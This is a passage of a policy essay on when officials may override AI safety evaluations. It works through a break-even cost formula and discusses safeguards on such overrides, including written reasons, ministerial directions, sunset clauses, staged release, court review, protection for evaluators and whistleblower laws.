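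Tabarrok's argument supports an override power less than it seems to. Reviewers may be too cautious because they fear blame, but an override gives the decision to someone who may not be cautious enough.

Claims of emergency are also hard to check, because the official who makes one often controls the evidence. In May 2019 US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency to complete about $8 billion of arms sales, mainly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, without the usual waiting period for Congress to object. He cited a threat from Iran. Congress voted to block the sales, but the president vetoed its resolutions and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

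With AI, much of the evidence may be classified. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the June 2026 order with drug and vehicle approvals, which leave published criteria or records that outsiders can eventually examine. An official who cites a foreign competitor to justify skipping an evaluation can do so again for the next model, since another competitor will nearly always be close to a launch.

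The harm from a mistake depends partly on whether anyone can reverse it. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, and anyone with a copy can try to remove the model's safeguards. By comparison, a needless evaluation wastes only a few weeks.

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and thinks the race to superintelligence threatens his chance of reaching 65. Bostrom counts only people already alive. If future generations count too, a catastrophe that killed everyone would be far worse, and a longer wait would be easier to justify. Bostrom leaves that analysis for later work.

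### A break-even calculation

A simple formula shows what the two sides disagree about. An evaluation is worth its delay when

p × d × L > c × T

Here p is the chance that the model is seriously dangerous, and d is the chance that the evaluation finds the danger and somebody averts the harm. L is the loss if nobody averts the harm, c is the loss from each day of delay, and T is the number of days of delay.

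Suppose, for illustration, that p is 1%, d is 60% and L is $1 billion. The evaluation then prevents an expected loss of $6 million. If it takes 30 days, it is worth doing as long as each day of delay costs less than $200,000. If L is $100 billion instead, the break-even cost rises to $20 million a day.

| Length of evaluation | Break-even cost per day, $1 billion loss | Break-even cost per day, $100 billion loss |
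|---|---|---|
| 4 days | $1.5 million | $150 million |
| 30 days | $200,000 | $20 million |
| 90 days | about $67,000 | about $6.7 million |

American agencies often value a prevented death at $10 million or more in their cost-benefit studies. At $10 million per death, skipping the 30-day evaluation is justified for a model that would save one life a day if it could do at most $1 billion of damage, but not if it could do $100 billion.

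The table assumes that a short test finds as much as a long one, which is unlikely. Suppose the first four days give a 40% chance of catching and averting the danger, and another 26 days raise that chance to 60%. With a possible loss of $1 billion, each of the first four days is worth $1 million, and each later day about $77,000. If delay costs $200,000 a day, the official should shorten the evaluation to four days instead of skipping it.

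The formula leaves out false alarms. If there is a 5% chance that the evaluator will wrongly hold back a safe model for another 100 days, the expected delay grows by about five days, and the break-even cost falls from $200,000 to about $171,000. The formula also treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a certain small one, although most people would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe. It omits the extra care developers may take when they expect a test, and the lessons evaluators can apply to the next model. It also doesn't show who bears the losses, since the developer loses sales during a delay while strangers may suffer the attack.

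The least reliable number is p, because nobody can measure how likely a new model is to be dangerous. If p is 0.1% instead of 1%, the break-even cost falls to $20,000 a day. Officials can therefore reach almost any answer by choosing p, so a law that relies on such a calculation should make them publish their estimate of p.

Overrides also lower d. If officials ignore half of all warnings, d falls from 60% to 30% and the break-even cost halves. Frequent overrides can therefore make evaluations look like a waste of time.

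Suppose an evaluator finds a danger, and the finding raises the estimated probability of a $1 billion loss to 50%. If the developer could fix the problem completely in 30 days, waiting for the fix would avoid an expected loss of $500 million, or almost $17 million for each day of delay. An official who overrides a bad result therefore needs a much stronger reason than one who skips a test on an ordinary model.

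Skipping or shortening an evaluation is easiest to justify when defenders need the model during an attack already under way and the developer can withdraw it later. The case is weakest when a company wants to publish a model's weights because a rival is about to launch.

Officials often have options between releasing a model and blocking it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that regulators could eventually authorise high-risk models based on independent tests. If the results were not good enough, regulators could ask for more tests, further training or stronger safeguards.

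### Making officials explain and sign

When officials give written reasons, others can test them. A judge, for example, rejected Sebelius's reasons for blocking Plan B. But the reasons must be specific, and those for the Clean Air Act exemptions were not. For AI, a law could require the official to answer each of the evaluator's main findings.

Publishing the evaluator's report lets the public judge those reasons. Congress required this for reactor safety advice after the dispute over Fermi 1. The report must also come out in time. AISI's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra appeared only after the launch.

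Britain has a well-tested way of making a named person responsible for an override. The senior official in a department, usually the permanent secretary, checks whether major spending plans are lawful, proper, practical and good value. If a plan fails any of these tests and the minister still wants to go ahead, the official asks for a written order, called a ministerial direction. The minister then takes responsibility for the decision, as the Institute for Government explains. Since 2011 the government has been expected to publish these orders unless the matter must stay confidential, according to its *Ministerial Directions* page.

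The requirement seems to make ministers hesitate without stopping them in a crisis. Durrant counted 19 directions in 2020, 14 of them about Covid-19, compared with an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade. He thinks moving quickly was clearly right at the start of the pandemic, but warns that each direction gets less scrutiny when there are many, and that ministers have sometimes delayed publication for months. One direction that was published late concerned public money for a planned garden bridge in London.

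Directions cover spending rather than product safety, but the procedure would be easy to copy. A minister who wanted to release a model against AISI's advice would have to sign an order stating that the release went against that advice. This would do less to restrain a politician who was proud of overruling the experts.

### Limiting what an override can do

Sunset clauses sometimes work. A surveillance power in section 215 of the Patriot Act lapsed in March 2020 because Congress could not agree on a renewal. But sunset clauses do little if renewal is easy. Presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 national emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. Congress has also repeatedly extended its ban on safety rules for private spaceflight. A stricter clause would require new evidence from the evaluator before each renewal.

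A limited release lets the people who most need a model use it while testing continues. This lowers both the harm from delay and the possible loss in the formula. OpenAI tried a version of this in 2019, when it released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over nine months and reported no strong evidence of misuse. But two computer scientists published their own copy of the full model before OpenAI had finished, so a staged release may delay full access only until competitors catch up.

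The June 2026 order also provides for early access by "trusted partners" but does not specify how a company qualifies. In her article for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu proposes that the government's standards institute publish criteria based on what a company does. Without published criteria, an official could give a favoured company early access, and its competitors could not show that they had been treated unfairly.

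Testing after release can find dangers that no earlier test could, such as the Johnson & Johnson vaccine's rare blood clots. But companies and regulators move more slowly once a product is earning money. In 2011 the FDA gave provisional approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker ran another trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit, yet the drug stayed on the market until 2023. An AI law could avoid this delay by automatically ending a provisional release if the developer missed a testing deadline. That would work only for models the developer could still switch off.

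### Telling the legislature and going to court

Notifying the legislature works best before the override takes effect. British departments must tell the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, about each ministerial direction, and the office informs a committee that can investigate. American law normally gives Congress time to object before a large arms sale goes ahead, but Pompeo's emergency declaration eliminated that period. An AI law with a similar emergency exception could also leave legislators no time to object.

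Courts can reverse an override, but often only after it has had much of its effect. The Michigan coal plant, for example, had already run for about 16 extra months. For an AI model, a short mandatory wait between the official's decision and the release would give a judge time to act. The law would also have to specify who may sue.

### Protecting the evaluators

When Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office in 2025, the office kept its legal duties but lost much of its ability to carry them out. Congress had created the office after a series of failures, including deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*.

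A year after the cuts, GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The changes had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and sometimes oversaw weapons outside their expertise. They told GAO that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. These employees had an interest in a larger office, but GAO reached a similar conclusion about the office's capacity.

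The office also oversaw few of the Pentagon's fast-track programmes, which skip some of the usual steps in buying weapons. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to cover more, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff feared that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid tests required by law. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of these programmes and whether the office's director needs more authority over staffing.

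CAISI has even less protection. In May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments but still had no permanent legal basis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Collin Burns gave up shares in Anthropic to become its director, then lost the job after four days. The White House was reportedly worried about his ties to the company. Avoiding conflicts of interest is legitimate, but his removal also showed his successors how easily they could lose the job. Some lawmakers have drafted bills to establish CAISI in law. A bill would protect CAISI better if it also set a minimum budget and a fixed term for the director, although the president might still be able to dismiss the director early.

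The federally funded research centres that Liu wants to use as assessors depend on the government for money. The Institute for Defense Analyses, one of the organisations she names, manages test data for the Pentagon's testing office. After Hegseth's order, a halt to work on a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. Such a centre would be well protected from pressure by an AI company, but not by the department that funds it.

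Congress could instead place an AI evaluator in the legislative branch, alongside GAO. The president cannot dismiss GAO's head, who serves a 15-year term. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), such an evaluator could not enforce the law, so it could publish a warning about a model but could not block the model.

Whistleblower laws protect people who reveal that someone has suppressed a finding, though they are better at getting information out than at protecting careers. Rick Bright was removed from his post in April 2020 after resisting wider use of hydroxychloroquine. His lawyers said the federal office that protects whistleblowers had found reasonable grounds to suspect retaliation, but he never got the job back. California's SB 53 protects AI company employees who work on serious safety risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley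 introduced in May 2025, would extend protection nationwide. Outside evaluators might also need a law that voids any confidentiality clause preventing them from warning the government.

### The safeguards in AI rules and proposals

Current AI rules and proposals already contain versions of most of these safeguards, but each has a gap that an official could use.

| Safeguard | AI rule or proposal | Gap |
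|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | FRONTIER Act, for suspending a model | None needed for leaving a model on sale after a warning |
| Published reports | FRONTIER Act, with redactions | Urgent supplemental reports can stay private |
| Named decision-maker | M-25-21, for agency waivers | The same official promotes the use of AI |
| Sunset clause | SANDBOX Act, two-year waivers | Renewable for up to ten years in total |
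| Limited release | June 2026 executive order | No public criteria for trusted partners |
| Testing after release | FRONTIER Act, reports every six months | A company need not follow every recommendation |
| Notice to Congress | FRONTIER Act, for emergency orders | No notice if the secretary ignores a warning |
| Court review | Anthropic's draft bill | A judge can act only if the Commerce Department asks |
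| Funding and tenure | Draft bills to establish CAISI in law | Legal status alone does not guarantee staff |
| Whistleblower protection | SB 53 and Grassley's bill | Outside evaluators may still face confidentiality clauses |
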